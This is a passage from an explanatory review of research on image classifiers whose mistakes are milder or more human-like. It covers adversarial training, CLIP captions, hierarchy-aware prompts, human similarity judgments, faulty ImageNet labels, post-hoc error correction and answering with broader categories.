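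The successful version used split labels for 200 passes through the data, followed by 100 passes of ordinary training. Its mistakes were still more severe than the ordinary network's on clean images, but they were the mildest of any network's on strongly attacked ones. Abreu and colleagues also tested three of the networks on 19 ordinary kinds of distortion, such as blur and changed contrast. The table shows for how many kinds each network made the mildest mistakes:

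| Network | Weakest distortion | Strongest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 11 | 4 |
| standard adversarial training | 0 | 6 |
| attacks towards similar classes, then ordinary training | 8 | 9 |

With the distortions at full strength, the two-stage network beat the ordinary one on 15 of the 19 kinds. The attacks may not be responsible, since the split labels alone might have had the same effect. A network trained on split labels without attacks would have been a useful control. The two-stage network also trained for 300 passes, compared with 200 for the ordinary one. A pass with attacks took about ten minutes instead of one, so the whole procedure took about 35 hours, roughly ten times as long as ordinary training.

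### The cost on clean images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. One explanation, which Abreu and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Ilyas and others, is that images contain "non-robust" features, patterns that help to predict the label but that people can't see and an attacker can easily change. A network that learns to ignore these features is harder to fool, but it loses information that would help it classify ordinary images.

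The CIFAR-100 results suggest that such a network makes less human-like mistakes, although one might expect the opposite because it can use only patterns that survive an attack. Abreu and colleagues suggest that non-robust features may carry more information about which classes are related than researchers had assumed. Their paper doesn't report top-1 accuracy, so it doesn't show how the two-stage method affects accuracy on clean images or whether the number of mistakes changed along with their severity.

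Gradient regularisation seems to reduce accuracy less. In their main experiments, Ross and Doshi-Velez considered only values of $\lambda$ that kept at least 97% of normal accuracy on clean images. For a network with 95% accuracy, that would allow a drop to about 92%, but they say the differences tended not to be significant. They trained the networks in the human experiment for a shorter time and with a different penalty, so the 97% limit may not apply to the networks that people rated. They also tested only small networks on simple images. Gradient regularisation slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

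Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on images that differ from the training set, even when no attacker has altered them. The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues included five ResNet-50 networks with different degrees of adversarial training on ImageNet. Networks with stronger adversarial training relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do, but were less accurate on randomly distorted images. Rotating the images by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. By contrast, the networks trained on human soft labels from CIFAR-10H resisted a weak attack slightly better without losing accuracy on clean images.

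Bertinetto and colleagues speculated that the trade-off between accuracy and milder mistakes might be related to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If both had the same cause, adversarial training should have made mistakes milder while lowering accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 it made them more severe.

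## Models trained on captions or on human similarity judgments

Unlike adversarial training, teaching a network to match images with captions or to learn which images people consider similar may make its mistakes milder, even though neither method penalises severity.

Caption-trained networks make milder mistakes on average than networks trained on ImageNet labels, but it is less clear that they make fewer severe ones. Training on human similarity judgments brings networks much closer to people's views of what belongs together, and usually raises accuracy when labelled examples are scarce or the test images are unusual. Faulty ImageNet labels complicate all these comparisons, because some answers that look like the worst mistakes are reasonable.

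### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network. Each turns its input into a vector. Training raises the dot product between an image's vector and its own caption's vector, and lowers the dot products between the image's vector and other captions' vectors.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a dog". The program outputs the label whose text vector has the largest dot product with the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

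*Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) compares CLIP with vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet labels. The transformers tended to make more mistakes than CLIP at LCA heights of 7 or above, on a tree of height 13. The paper shows this result in a histogram, without averages.

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, give figures for individual networks. Their distance measures how much more specific the true label is than the smallest category it shares with the prediction, so the values aren't comparable with LCA heights. The averages cover only the mistakes:

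| Network | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Average distance of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | labels | 69.8% | 6.64 |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 73.3% | 6.54 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | captions | 57.9% | 6.33 |
| CLIP, larger ResNet | captions | 64.1% | 6.17 |

The objection that Karthik and colleagues raised against mean severity applies here too. The CLIP ResNet-50 makes 1,540 more mistakes per 10,000 images than the ordinary one. Its lower average could be explained if every old mistake remained unchanged and the new ones had an average distance of about 6.0, only slightly milder than usual. The larger CLIP network is better evidence. It makes 570 more mistakes per 10,000 images than ResNet-18, and those would need an average distance of only 3.6 to explain its lower average. Some of its old mistakes probably did become milder, although a larger network might have achieved this without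 captions.

Shi and colleagues tested 75 models and found that ranking them by accuracy and by the severity of their mistakes no longer gave the same order once caption-trained models were included. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge had dropped their hierarchical score because the two rankings agreed. Severity on ImageNet explained 92% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of images of objects in unfamiliar positions and settings, while ImageNet accuracy explained 27%. But on ImageNet-v2, which closely resembles the original, ImageNet accuracy was by far the better predictor (96% against 34%). Caption-trained models do worse on ImageNet and better on unusual images than label-trained ones, so any measure on which they do better as a group would correlate well with accuracy on ObjectNet.

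### Why captions might help

Captions connect labels that cross-entropy treats as unrelated. People write about dogs and wolves with many of the same words, so the text network can give similar vectors to "a dog running in the snow" and "a wolf running in the snow". Training then pushes the image network to give similar vectors to images with these captions. Liang and Davis argue similarly that captions implicitly teach the image network how classes relate.

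*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) tested whether the members of each WordNet category are closer to the category, by angle, than non-members are. Trained CLIP text networks rarely violated this order, while a text network with random weights did so much more often. Raw pixels already contained some of the hierarchy, and training strengthened it in the image vectors.

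Shi and colleagues also built class trees by clustering each network's image features, then used the trees to make soft labels for training a ResNet-18. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, accuracy was 31.9% without soft labels. It rose to 32.4% with soft labels from an ordinary ResNet-18's tree, 33.7% with those from a caption-trained network's tree and 35.1% with those from the WordNet tree.

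Captions may only partly explain why these models' mistakes are less surprising, because caption-trained models also usually learn from far more images. Peychev and colleagues linked training on more images to fewer severe failures. A fair test would be to train two networks on the same images, one with captions and one with labels.

In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026), caption-trained models with higher zero-shot accuracy tended to organise classes less as people do, judging by their agreement with three hierarchies that people had built. The correlations between accuracy and agreement were weak to moderate, between about −0.2 and −0.45.

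Classifying by text also introduces new kinds of error. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was less prone to misleading associations than classifiers trained directly on its image features, but much worse at handling ambiguous class names and text in the image. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. Confusing the two is a severe mistake on any sensible class hierarchy, though a person who knows how the classifier works might guess the cause.

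### Describing each class by its place in the tree

CLIP's answers depend on the class texts, so rewriting those texts can change its mistakes. Liang and Davis did this with HAPrompts, which requires no training and uses two kinds of question to get a language model to describe each class.

Comparative questions ask how a class looks different from its neighbours in the tree. For "cleaver", which belongs to knives and then to edge tools, the neighbours include "letter opener" (another knife), "hatchet" (another edge tool) and "power tool". The questions compare a cleaver with nearby classes one by one, but with chainsaws and power drills together as power tools. Path-based questions ask what a cleaver looks like and add that it is a type of knife or edge tool. Without these hints, the language model sometimes mistook "hay" for the greeting "hey".

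CLIP's text network turns each answer into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the class. Liang and Davis compared this with CLIP's standard texts, with conditional risk minimisation (the rule that picks the label with the lowest expected cost), and with CuPL, an earlier method that asks a language model for descriptions without using a tree. Each cell gives top-1 accuracy and mean mistake severity:

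| Dataset (tree height) | Standard texts | Lowest expected cost | CuPL | HAPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101, dishes (4) | 93.86%, 2.45 | 93.87%, 2.42 | 93.06%, 2.42 | 93.86%, 2.42 |
| UCF-101, human actions (3) | 77.50%, 1.59 | 77.37%, 1.57 | 77.21%, 1.68 | 79.78%, 1.59 |
| CUB-200, birds (3) | 62.93%, 1.22 | 63.05%, 1.20 | 66.98%, 1.21 | 66.90%, 1.19 |
| SUN-324, scenes (4) | 70.08%, 1.66 | 70.28%, 1.60 | 73.17%, 1.54 | 74.78%, 1.55 |
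| ImageNet (13) | 76.58%, 5.46 | 76.46%, 5.39 | 76.53%, 5.42 | 77.12%, 5.38 |

HAPrompts never lowered accuracy or raised severity compared with the standard texts. Most of the benefit came from fewer mistakes. On SUN-324, for example, the number of mistakes fell by about 16% and their average height by 7%.

The hierarchy itself helped less than it appears to in the table. On birds, CuPL's descriptions raised accuracy just as much without a tree. On ImageNet, the half-point gain depended on using descriptions from ChatGPT, as Liang and Davis did for their main results. With descriptions from Claude, accuracy was 76.45%, slightly below the standard texts, although severity was still low at 5.36. ChatGPT also helped to build the trees for Food-101 and UCF-101, so it influenced both the descriptions and the scoring on those two datasets.

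In one experiment, Liang and Davis used only some of the questions, so the language model compared each class only with its closest neighbours. The mean severity of mistakes fell on ImageNet and UCF-101, but accuracy dropped significantly. They attribute the lower severity to the familiar problem of many additional mild mistakes.

Other ways of giving CLIP a hierarchy have hurt its performance considerably. When Liang and Davis supplied their tree to HIE, which combines scores from several levels, its accuracy on ImageNet was only 68.65%, with a severity of 7.09. *MYOPIA* (2026) tested CHiLS, which combines scores from two levels. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 79.0% on CIFAR-10 but rose by 0.9 points on a set of traffic signs. HAPrompts uses the tree only to write better descriptions and still compares all the final labels directly, so an early error about the broad category can't rule out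 the right answer.

Shi and colleagues had more success with text of the form "A, which is a type of B, which is a type of C". It raised accuracy for every model they tried and worked better than text that used randomly chosen parents or listed the parents without explaining the relationship.

They also trained new final layers on top of fixed networks with a sum of cross-entropy and a soft-label loss based on WordNet, then averaged the result with a layer trained on cross-entropy alone. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or rose by up to 0.3 points for all six networks. On ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 improved from 36.5% to 42.5%. Bertinetto and colleagues' strong soft labels had lowered accuracy by many points, so keeping some cross-entropy training seems to matter. The reported gains are in accuracy, so they don't show whether the remaining mistakes became milder.

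### Multimodal language models as classifiers

Multimodal language models take images as well as text and answer in words, so using one as a classifier means turning its answer into a label. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, did this in several ways for images from 625 ImageNet classes. The most demanding version lists all 1,000 class names in the prompt and asks the model to choose one. GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 5.3% of images, and LLaVA-OneVision did so for 26.8%. Kisel and colleagues replaced each of these answers with the class name closest in meaning.

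With this correction, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 90.1% for EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Technical problems prevented reliable tests of GPT-5, so the comparison used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The gap may well be smaller for current models.

Their multiple-choice test offers an indirect look at severity. On one image from each class, GPT-4o chose between the official label and three others:

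| Alternatives to the official label | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| three random classes | 99.6% |
| three classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| all 999 other classes | 74.7% |

GPT-4o almost never chose a random class over the right one, so most of its mistakes probably involve labels that resemble the true one or describe something else in the picture. But a test with only three random classes is weak, because a list of 999 gives the model many more chances to choose an absurd answer.

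*Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) fine-tuned small multimodal models to name plants and animals at six taxonomic levels. A version of LLaVA-OneVision with 4 billion weights got all six levels right for about 6% of images, but it got about 62% of the individual levels right, so its wrong answers were often partly right. Adding a training term that encourages the model to represent the taxonomy raised the share of correct levels to about 63% without lowering the share of fully correct answers. The broad levels have fewer categories and are easier, so these scores partly reflect easy questions.

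*The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) also found that wrong answers were usually similar to the correct ones, such as a bird mistaken for a similar-looking bird, and that the same confusions recurred. On fine-grained classification, the 100 most common confusions accounted for 45.5% of later mistakes, and 94.2% of later mistakes repeated a confusion seen in earlier data. A user could in principle learn the most common confusions and know which answers to check.

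Free-text answers are hard to score because a correct answer can be too general to be useful. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) reports that recent multimodal models, when free to name anything, are mostly correct but too generic. The measures also differ between studies. *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines lowest common ancestor (LCA) error as the larger of the two labels' distances to that ancestor, which isn't always the ancestor's height. Severity figures from these studies therefore can't be compared directly with those for ordinary classifiers.

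### Learning from odd-one-out judgments

Captions contain human knowledge about categories only indirectly. Researchers can also train networks on people's similarity judgments, but an older result suggested that this might conflict with accuracy. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 ImageNet networks with people on which parts of an image they rely on to categorise it and how they use those parts. The more accurate networks were less like people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that this trade-off appeared in three separate datasets.

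Fel and colleagues also showed that the trade-off across the 84 networks, which were trained in the ordinary way, isn't inevitable. Their own training routine, the neural harmonizer, made networks more accurate and their strategies more human-like at the same time.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different method, called AligNet. It starts from a public collection of 4.7 million human judgments. For each judgment, a person saw three images and picked the odd one out, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. The method then follows three steps.

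1. **Train a teacher.** The teacher is SigLIP, a caption-trained model similar to CLIP. AligNet leaves the network itself alone and learns a linear adjustment of its image vectors, so that similar vectors correspond to images people consider similar. With $s_{ij}$ for the dot product between the adjusted vectors of images $i$ and $j$, the probability that $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair is

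$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

If the dot product is 2 for dog and wolf and 0 for each pair that includes the airplane, the airplane has a 79% probability of being the odd one out. The targets are also probabilities, estimated from how much people disagree, so the model isn't pushed toward a confident answer on an ambiguous triplet.

2. **Generate new judgments.** People had judged only 1,854 images, which is too few to retrain a large network. The researchers therefore sorted the ImageNet training images into clusters using the teacher's vectors. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and let the teacher supply the probabilities.

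3. **Fine-tune a student.** An existing network learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. A penalty on changes to its weights helps preserve what it learned before.

The adjustment raised SigLIP's agreement with people on the odd-one-out task from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the highest achievable score is about 66.7% because people disagree with each other. Caption training alone had therefore left SigLIP well below that limit.

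To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgments from 473 people. On triplets of three broadly different things, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels agreed with the majority of people only 36.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. The best network before fine-tuning reached 57.4%. After fine-tuning, every network scored between 65.7% and 68.6%, more than the 61.9% agreement between one person and the majority of the others. A network can exceed that figure because individuals' answers vary, and it can learn the typical answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better networks did before fine-tuning.

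Fine-tuning also made the students' uncertainty more human-like. On the broad triplets, the correlation between their uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

In the original label-trained transformer, for example, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, they lay closer to pictures of other animals.

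Accuracy mostly improved. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the networks' features with one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also rose for all networks on tests where the training and test images came from different subgroups, and by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. These tests favour features that transfer well. They don't measure ordinary top-1 accuracy with plenty of labelled images, which is where tree-based losses lowered accuracy most.

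Some of the accuracy gains may also come from the teacher, since a student can benefit from imitating a strong model even without human judgments. The main results don't measure how severe the mistakes are. A model that represents lizards much like other animals seems less likely to mistake a lizard for a fruit. But bringing related classes closer together could also make them harder to tell apart, so experiments would still need to show that mistakes become milder without becoming more frequent. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgments are flawed and vary between cultures, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable.

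### Severe mistakes that were faults in the labels

All the ImageNet figures assume that the official label is right. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked this in *When does dough become a bagel?* by reviewing every apparent mistake that one strong model made on a subset of about 20,000 images. The model was a vision transformer with 3 billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. Earlier reviewers had listed all the labels they considered acceptable for each image in the subset.

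The model made 676 apparent mistakes even when judged against these more generous labels. Five reviewers examined them and discussed those they disagreed about. They rejected 298 (44%) as mistakes because the model's answer was correct or debatable, or because the official label was faulty. The paper's title refers to one of these cases, an unbaked bagel labeled "dough".

The reviewers rated about 41% of the 378 real mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understands the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model classified a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Major mistakes thus made up less than a quarter of the original 676 and affected fewer than one in 100 images.

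The review also tested how well WordNet distance matches experts' judgments of similarity. When the true and predicted labels had the same parent, the reviewers classed 81% of the mistakes as confusions between similar things. At a distance of three levels, the share was still 54%. Some similar things are even further apart, such as goblets and vases, which are separated by four levels.

The discrepancy is even larger for some pictures. One labeled "syringe" shows a chinchilla, which the model called a hamster. ImageNet has no chinchilla class, so "hamster" is a sensible answer, but on a class tree it counts as mistaking a medical instrument for an animal.

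A second model, with a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%, made 249 real mistakes. About 89 of these (36%) were major, compared with 155 major mistakes for the first model. The difference between the two models' shares of major mistakes could easily be due to chance, so the more accurate model made fewer major mistakes, but its mistakes were not clearly milder. Unlike the fine-grained confusions in *The Value of Being Wrong*, the first model's confusions followed no consistent pattern. Most pairs of classes were confused only once or twice, which would make the confusions hard for a user to anticipate.

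Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes. A caption-trained model that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet got 24 right, more than any of the other three, even though it was the least accurate overall. This is weak evidence for captions, because the four models' mistakes determined which images were included. Much older networks, from AlexNet to the ResNets, mostly got between 10 and 25 right.

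Faulty labels don't affect all models equally. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel the 31,250 images in their study and accepted any correct label for each image. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 6.0 points and that of caption-trained SigLIP models by 3.0 to 4.0, while EVA-02's fell by 0.1. Part of the increase came from counting every answer as correct for the 4.3% of images that had no valid label, though the same rule applied to EVA-02.

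A likely reason is that a network trained on ImageNet labels also learns the labellers' habits, including the wrong ones. A model trained on captions has less opportunity to learn these habits, and it loses points for answers that people would accept. One picture in the study has the official label "breakwater", but the new labels are "albatross" and "mountain". GPT-4o answered "seagull", which mistakes a structure for a bird under the official label but only one seabird for another under the new ones. Comparisons that use the official labels may therefore make caption-trained models' mistakes look more severe than they are.

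## Correcting suspected mistakes, or answering with a broader category

A program can keep most of a network's answers and change only the doubtful ones. It can replace a doubtful label with a different category or with a broader one, such as "dog" when the breed is uncertain.

In a 2026 study, replacing suspect labels removed 8% of one network's confusions between cats and dogs, and a third of another's confusions between benign and malignant skin lesions. Accuracy rose in both cases, but the second network missed slightly more malignant lesions. Answering with broader categories can make a typical ImageNet network correct 95% of the time, but a correct answer may then be less specific, such as "animal" for a dog.

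### Detecting, sorting and flipping

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) classifies mistakes by whether they confuse two broad groups. Its first network identifies 37 pet breeds, 12 of cats and 25 of dogs. Mistaking one dog breed for another counts as a human-like error, while mistaking a dog for a cat counts as a non-human one. For skin lesions and prostate tissue, the two groups are benign and malignant.

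The network itself doesn't change. Two small models, both built from many decision trees, take its list of probabilities as their only input:

1. The detector predicts whether the top label is wrong. If it predicts that the label is right, the program keeps it.
2. For a label that the detector flags, the sorter predicts which kind of error it is. The program keeps the label if the prediction is "human-like".
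3. If the prediction is "non-human", the program switches to the most probable label in the other group.

Suppose the top label is "beagle", with probability 0.40, and the most probable cat breed is "Siamese", with probability 0.35. If the detector flags the label and the sorter predicts a non-human error, the answer becomes "Siamese". Because there are only two groups, a flip always corrects the species if it was wrong and always makes it wrong if it was right.

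The two models add about 0.1 milliseconds per image, less than 2% of the total time.

### How weak the detector is

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates score both models with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. For the detector, let $TP$ be the mistakes it flags, $FN$ the mistakes it misses, $FP$ the correct answers it flags and $TN$ the correct answers it leaves alone. Then

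$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Plain accuracy would make the detector look better than it is, because a model that never flagged anything would still be correct for 77% of the pets. Such a model's Matthews correlation would be no better than chance.

On the pets, the detector scored 0.32 and the sorter 0.26. The other scores in the paper imply roughly these counts for the detector:

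| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 1,220 | 3,060 |
| Network right | 750 | 13,470 |

The detector therefore found fewer than three in ten mistakes, and almost four in ten of its flags were false alarms. A simpler baseline, which flags every answer with below-average confidence, found about three-quarters of the mistakes, but about half of its flags were false. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates prefer their detector because fewer of its flags are false. The comparison is uneven because a stricter confidence threshold would probably have reduced the baseline's false alarms too.

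### What the flips changed

| | Cats and dogs | Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | Prostate tissue (SICAPv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 18,500 | 1,512 | 2,122 |
| Non-human errors | 1,843 → 1,702 | 220 → 145 | 191 → 167 |
| Human-like errors | 2,437 → 2,435 | 94 → 105 | 479 → 487 |
| All errors | 4,280 → 4,137 | 314 → 250 | 670 → 654 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 76.86% → 77.64% | 79.23% → 83.47% | 68.43% → 69.18% |

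Total errors fell on all three datasets, so the non-human errors weren't just replaced by an equal number of milder ones.

The gains on pets were all on images of cats. The number of cats called dogs fell from 848 to 705, while the number of dogs called cats rose from 995 to 997. The number of dogs given the wrong dog breed fell by 28, but a flip can only remove such an error by calling the dog a cat, so the rule turned at least 28 mild mistakes into severe ones.

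On skin lesions, non-human errors fell only because there were fewer false alarms. The number of benign lesions called malignant fell from 153 to 75, while the number of malignant lesions called benign rose from 67 to 70. This trade is worthwhile only if missing a malignant lesion is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. The prostate results are more reassuring because both kinds of error fell, missed cancers from 136 to 115 and false alarms from 55 to 52, even though the detector's Matthews correlation was only 0.09.

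These one-sided gains suggest that the first networks chose one group too often, and that the extra models partly corrected this. A much simpler method might do the same. The program could add up the probabilities in each group and adjust the threshold for choosing "malignant". The paper doesn't test this, but it reports that an ordinary network trained only to separate benign from malignant lesions put 89.4% of them in the right group, compared with 85.45% for the first network and 90.41% for the corrected answers. The two-way network thus achieved most of the improvement, although it can't name the type of lesion.

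### Are these errors really "non-human"?

The study did not ask people to judge the mistakes or label the same pictures. It sorts errors into human-like and non-human using only a two-level class hierarchy, so these labels measure plausibility at best. A person might well mistake a blurred cat for a dog, which the study counts as a non-human error. It counts calling a hairless Sphynx a long-haired Persian as human-like, though few people would make that mistake.

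The term fits skin lesions even less well, because telling benign from malignant lesions is hard for people too. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates concede that people may make some of these errors, but say their method still works because it targets harmful ones. Harmful mistakes aren't necessarily surprising, though. They also list relying on the outcome alone as a fundamental limitation, since it ignores how people and networks reach their decisions.

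The gains may not carry over to other data. The detector and sorter learn from the network's output on its own training images, where networks usually make fewer mistakes and are more confident than on new images. A different camera or hospital could change this pattern of mistakes and confidence again. The pet pictures are the best test of this because they came from the web and not from the training collection. Non-human errors fell by the smallest proportion on those pictures. The paper gives one result per dataset, without repeated runs or error bars.

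The two models also don't receive the picture as input, unlike the second network in the coarse-and-fine pairs described earlier. They can only learn which patterns of probability tend to go with mistakes.

### Why top-1 accuracy can't score a broader answer

Instead of guessing another specific label, a classifier can answer with a broader category. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) counts an answer as correct if it is the true label or any category that contains it, so "canine" and "animal" are both correct for a picture of a dog.

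Top-1 accuracy can't handle such answers. If only the exact label counts, "canine" is as wrong as "airplane". If every true category counts, a program can score 100% by answering "thing" each time. LCA height doesn't solve the problem either, as the small tree of animals and vehicles shows. For a picture of a dog:

| Answer | Correct | Exact | Information recall | LCA height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
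| dog | yes | yes | 100% | 0 |
| canine | yes | no | 67% | 1 |
| wolf | no | no | 67% | 1 |
| animal | yes | no | 33% | 2 |
| thing | yes | no | 0% | 3 |
| airplane | no | no | 0% | 3 |

"Canine" and "wolf" have the same height, although one is true and the other false.

Information recall comes from the measures in Valmadre (2022), in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points*. The information in a category $v$ is

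$$I(v) = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of labels in the tree}}{\text{number of labels in } v}$$

The tree has eight labels, so "dog" carries 3 bits, "canine" 2, "animal" 1 and "thing" 0. Recall is the information in the lowest common ancestor of the answer and the true label, divided by the information in the true label. For a dog, the answers "wolf" and "canine" get the same recall, so Valmadre pairs recall with a measure of correctness and plots one against the other. Each point on the curve, called an operating point, is a compromise between being right and being specific. Comparing two classifiers at a single point can mislead, because one may be giving vaguer answers.

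### Choosing an answer for a target accuracy

Suppose a network gives a picture probabilities of 0.50 for dog, 0.35 for wolf, 0.07 for lion and 0.08 for airplane. Adding up the labels in each category gives 0.85 for "canine", 0.92 for "animal" and 1 for "thing". In *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) start from the most probable label and climb the tree of categories until the probability reaches a threshold. The answer is "canine" with a threshold of 0.70 and "animal" with a threshold of 0.90.

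To find the threshold for a target accuracy, they use calibration images with known labels. For each image, they compute the lowest threshold that gives a correct answer. If the picture above shows a dog, any threshold works, but if it shows a wolf, the threshold must be above 0.50 so that the program climbs past "dog".

Suppose there are nine calibration images. The classifier's answers for five of them are right at any threshold, and the other four need thresholds of at least 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. With $n$ images and a target accuracy of $1-\alpha$, the method sorts these minimum thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. For a target of 80%, that is the eighth, 0.70, and the picture gets the answer "canine". For 90%, it is the ninth, 0.95, and the answer becomes "thing". Nine images are far too few in practice, and Goren and colleagues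 used 5,000. They prove that the accuracy on new images will probably be close to the target, within a margin that depends on the number of calibration images. The proof requires the new images to come from the same source as the calibration images, so a change of camera could break the guarantee.

Climbing can never turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as the flip rule can, because every category above a correct label is also correct. But climbing loses information when it replaces a correct "dog" with "canine".

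DARTS, the 2012 method by Deng and colleagues, picks whichever category in the tree has the largest $(I(v) + \lambda)\,p_v$, where $p_v$ is the category's probability. With $\lambda = 0$, "dog" scores 1.50, "canine" 1.70 and "animal" 0.92, so the answer is "canine". A larger $\lambda$ favours safer answers, and with $\lambda = 20$ the answer is "thing". DARTS searches for the value of $\lambda$ that meets the accuracy target on validation images. The method resembles choosing the specific label with the lowest expected cost, except that it can also answer with broader categories.

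### How much specificity a target costs

On 1,000 ImageNet classes, a classifier used by Deng and colleagues in 2012 correctly named the exact class for 41.5% of images. At a target accuracy of 90%, their DARTS algorithm gave a specific label for 28% of images, a broader category for 55%, and the uninformative answer "entity" for 17%.

Modern networks have to give up much less. Goren and colleagues tested 1,115 ImageNet networks and measured specificity as the information in the answer divided by the information in a single label, whether or not the answer was right:

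| Target accuracy | Specificity, climbing | Specificity, DARTS |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 99.5% | 0.26 | 0.13 |

On a list of 1,000 labels, a specificity of 0.76 corresponds to always naming a category of about five labels, and 0.40 corresponds to a category of about 63. Removing the last few mistakes therefore greatly reduces specificity. Climbing also came closer to targets of 90% and above, missing them by an average of 0.02 points, while DARTS missed by 0.4 to 0.7.

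Ordinary training is a strong starting point for broader answers. Valmadre trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 species with several losses and compared how much information the answers retained at a fixed level of correctness:

| Training method | Information recall at 90% correct | At 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary softmax and cross-entropy | 52.4% | 45.9% |
| separate choice at each fork of the tree | 42.0% | 35.7% |
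| soft-max-margin | 56.5% | 50.7% |

The second method, which chooses between broad groups first, did worse at every operating point. Valmadre suggests that broad categories are too varied to learn as single classes. In a separate test, a network trained on species labels and scored on a broad level reached 87.3%, compared with 82.7% for one trained on that level's own labels. Hierarchical cross-entropy did best at the setting that makes it the same as ordinary cross-entropy. Soft-max-margin, Valmadre's own loss, gives broader categories their own scores and requires a larger gap between the true label and wrong answers than between the true label and the categories that contain it. It did best on species in the training data but slightly worse than ordinary training on species the network had never seen.

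### Answers that no single category covers

Climbing loses useful information when the likely labels are far apart in the tree. In the earlier example with 0.40 for rose, 0.02 for tulip, 0.30 for bus and 0.28 for car, a threshold of 0.90 leaves only "thing". The answer "rose or vehicle" would be 98% likely to be right and much more useful. Den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025) build such mixed answers in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*. Their method looks for a short list of labels and categories that covers few labels in total, and guarantees that the list includes the true label as often as the user requires. In their preliminary user study, people preferred these lists. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, also find that allowing several categories instead of one leaves fewer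 candidate labels but makes the search harder.

Multimodal language models often answer too broadly even without a threshold. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* tested Qwen2.5VL-7B on identifying car and aircraft models, and almost 75% of its answers were correct but generic. When asked to be more specific, it gave more wrong answers. The best of 64 attempts was much more specific, and the researchers take this as evidence that the model has the knowledge. However, they used the true label to pick the best attempt, so some of the specific answers may have been lucky guesses. Their training method rewards an answer for matching the most specific correct answer among several attempts at the same image, so it doesn't push the model to guess beyond what it can recognise.

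A broad answer is sometimes the best anyone could give, because the photograph doesn't show the features that separate two species. *RealBirdID* (2026), a benchmark of bird pictures, tests whether classifiers can still name the genus in such cases and records why the species can't be determined.

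## What users gain and lose when mistakes become plausible

Researchers who try to make a classifier's mistakes milder often say they do so for the user. Olmo and colleagues, for example, argue that surprising mistakes make people lose trust in the system. But most of the studies described so far measured labels and probabilities, and nobody had to rely on the classifier.

In experiments with other kinds of AI system, people lost more trust when a system failed in ways a person wouldn't, and they worked better with a system whose errors followed a simple pattern. But plausible mistakes are probably harder to notice, and they can still do serious harm.

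### Explicability in robot planning

Olmo and colleagues took the idea of explicability from research on robots. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, normally the most efficient one. Someone watching the robot may have the wrong idea of what it can do. A long detour makes sense for a robot whose sensors can't detect a glass door, but it looks absurd to a person who doesn't know about that limitation.

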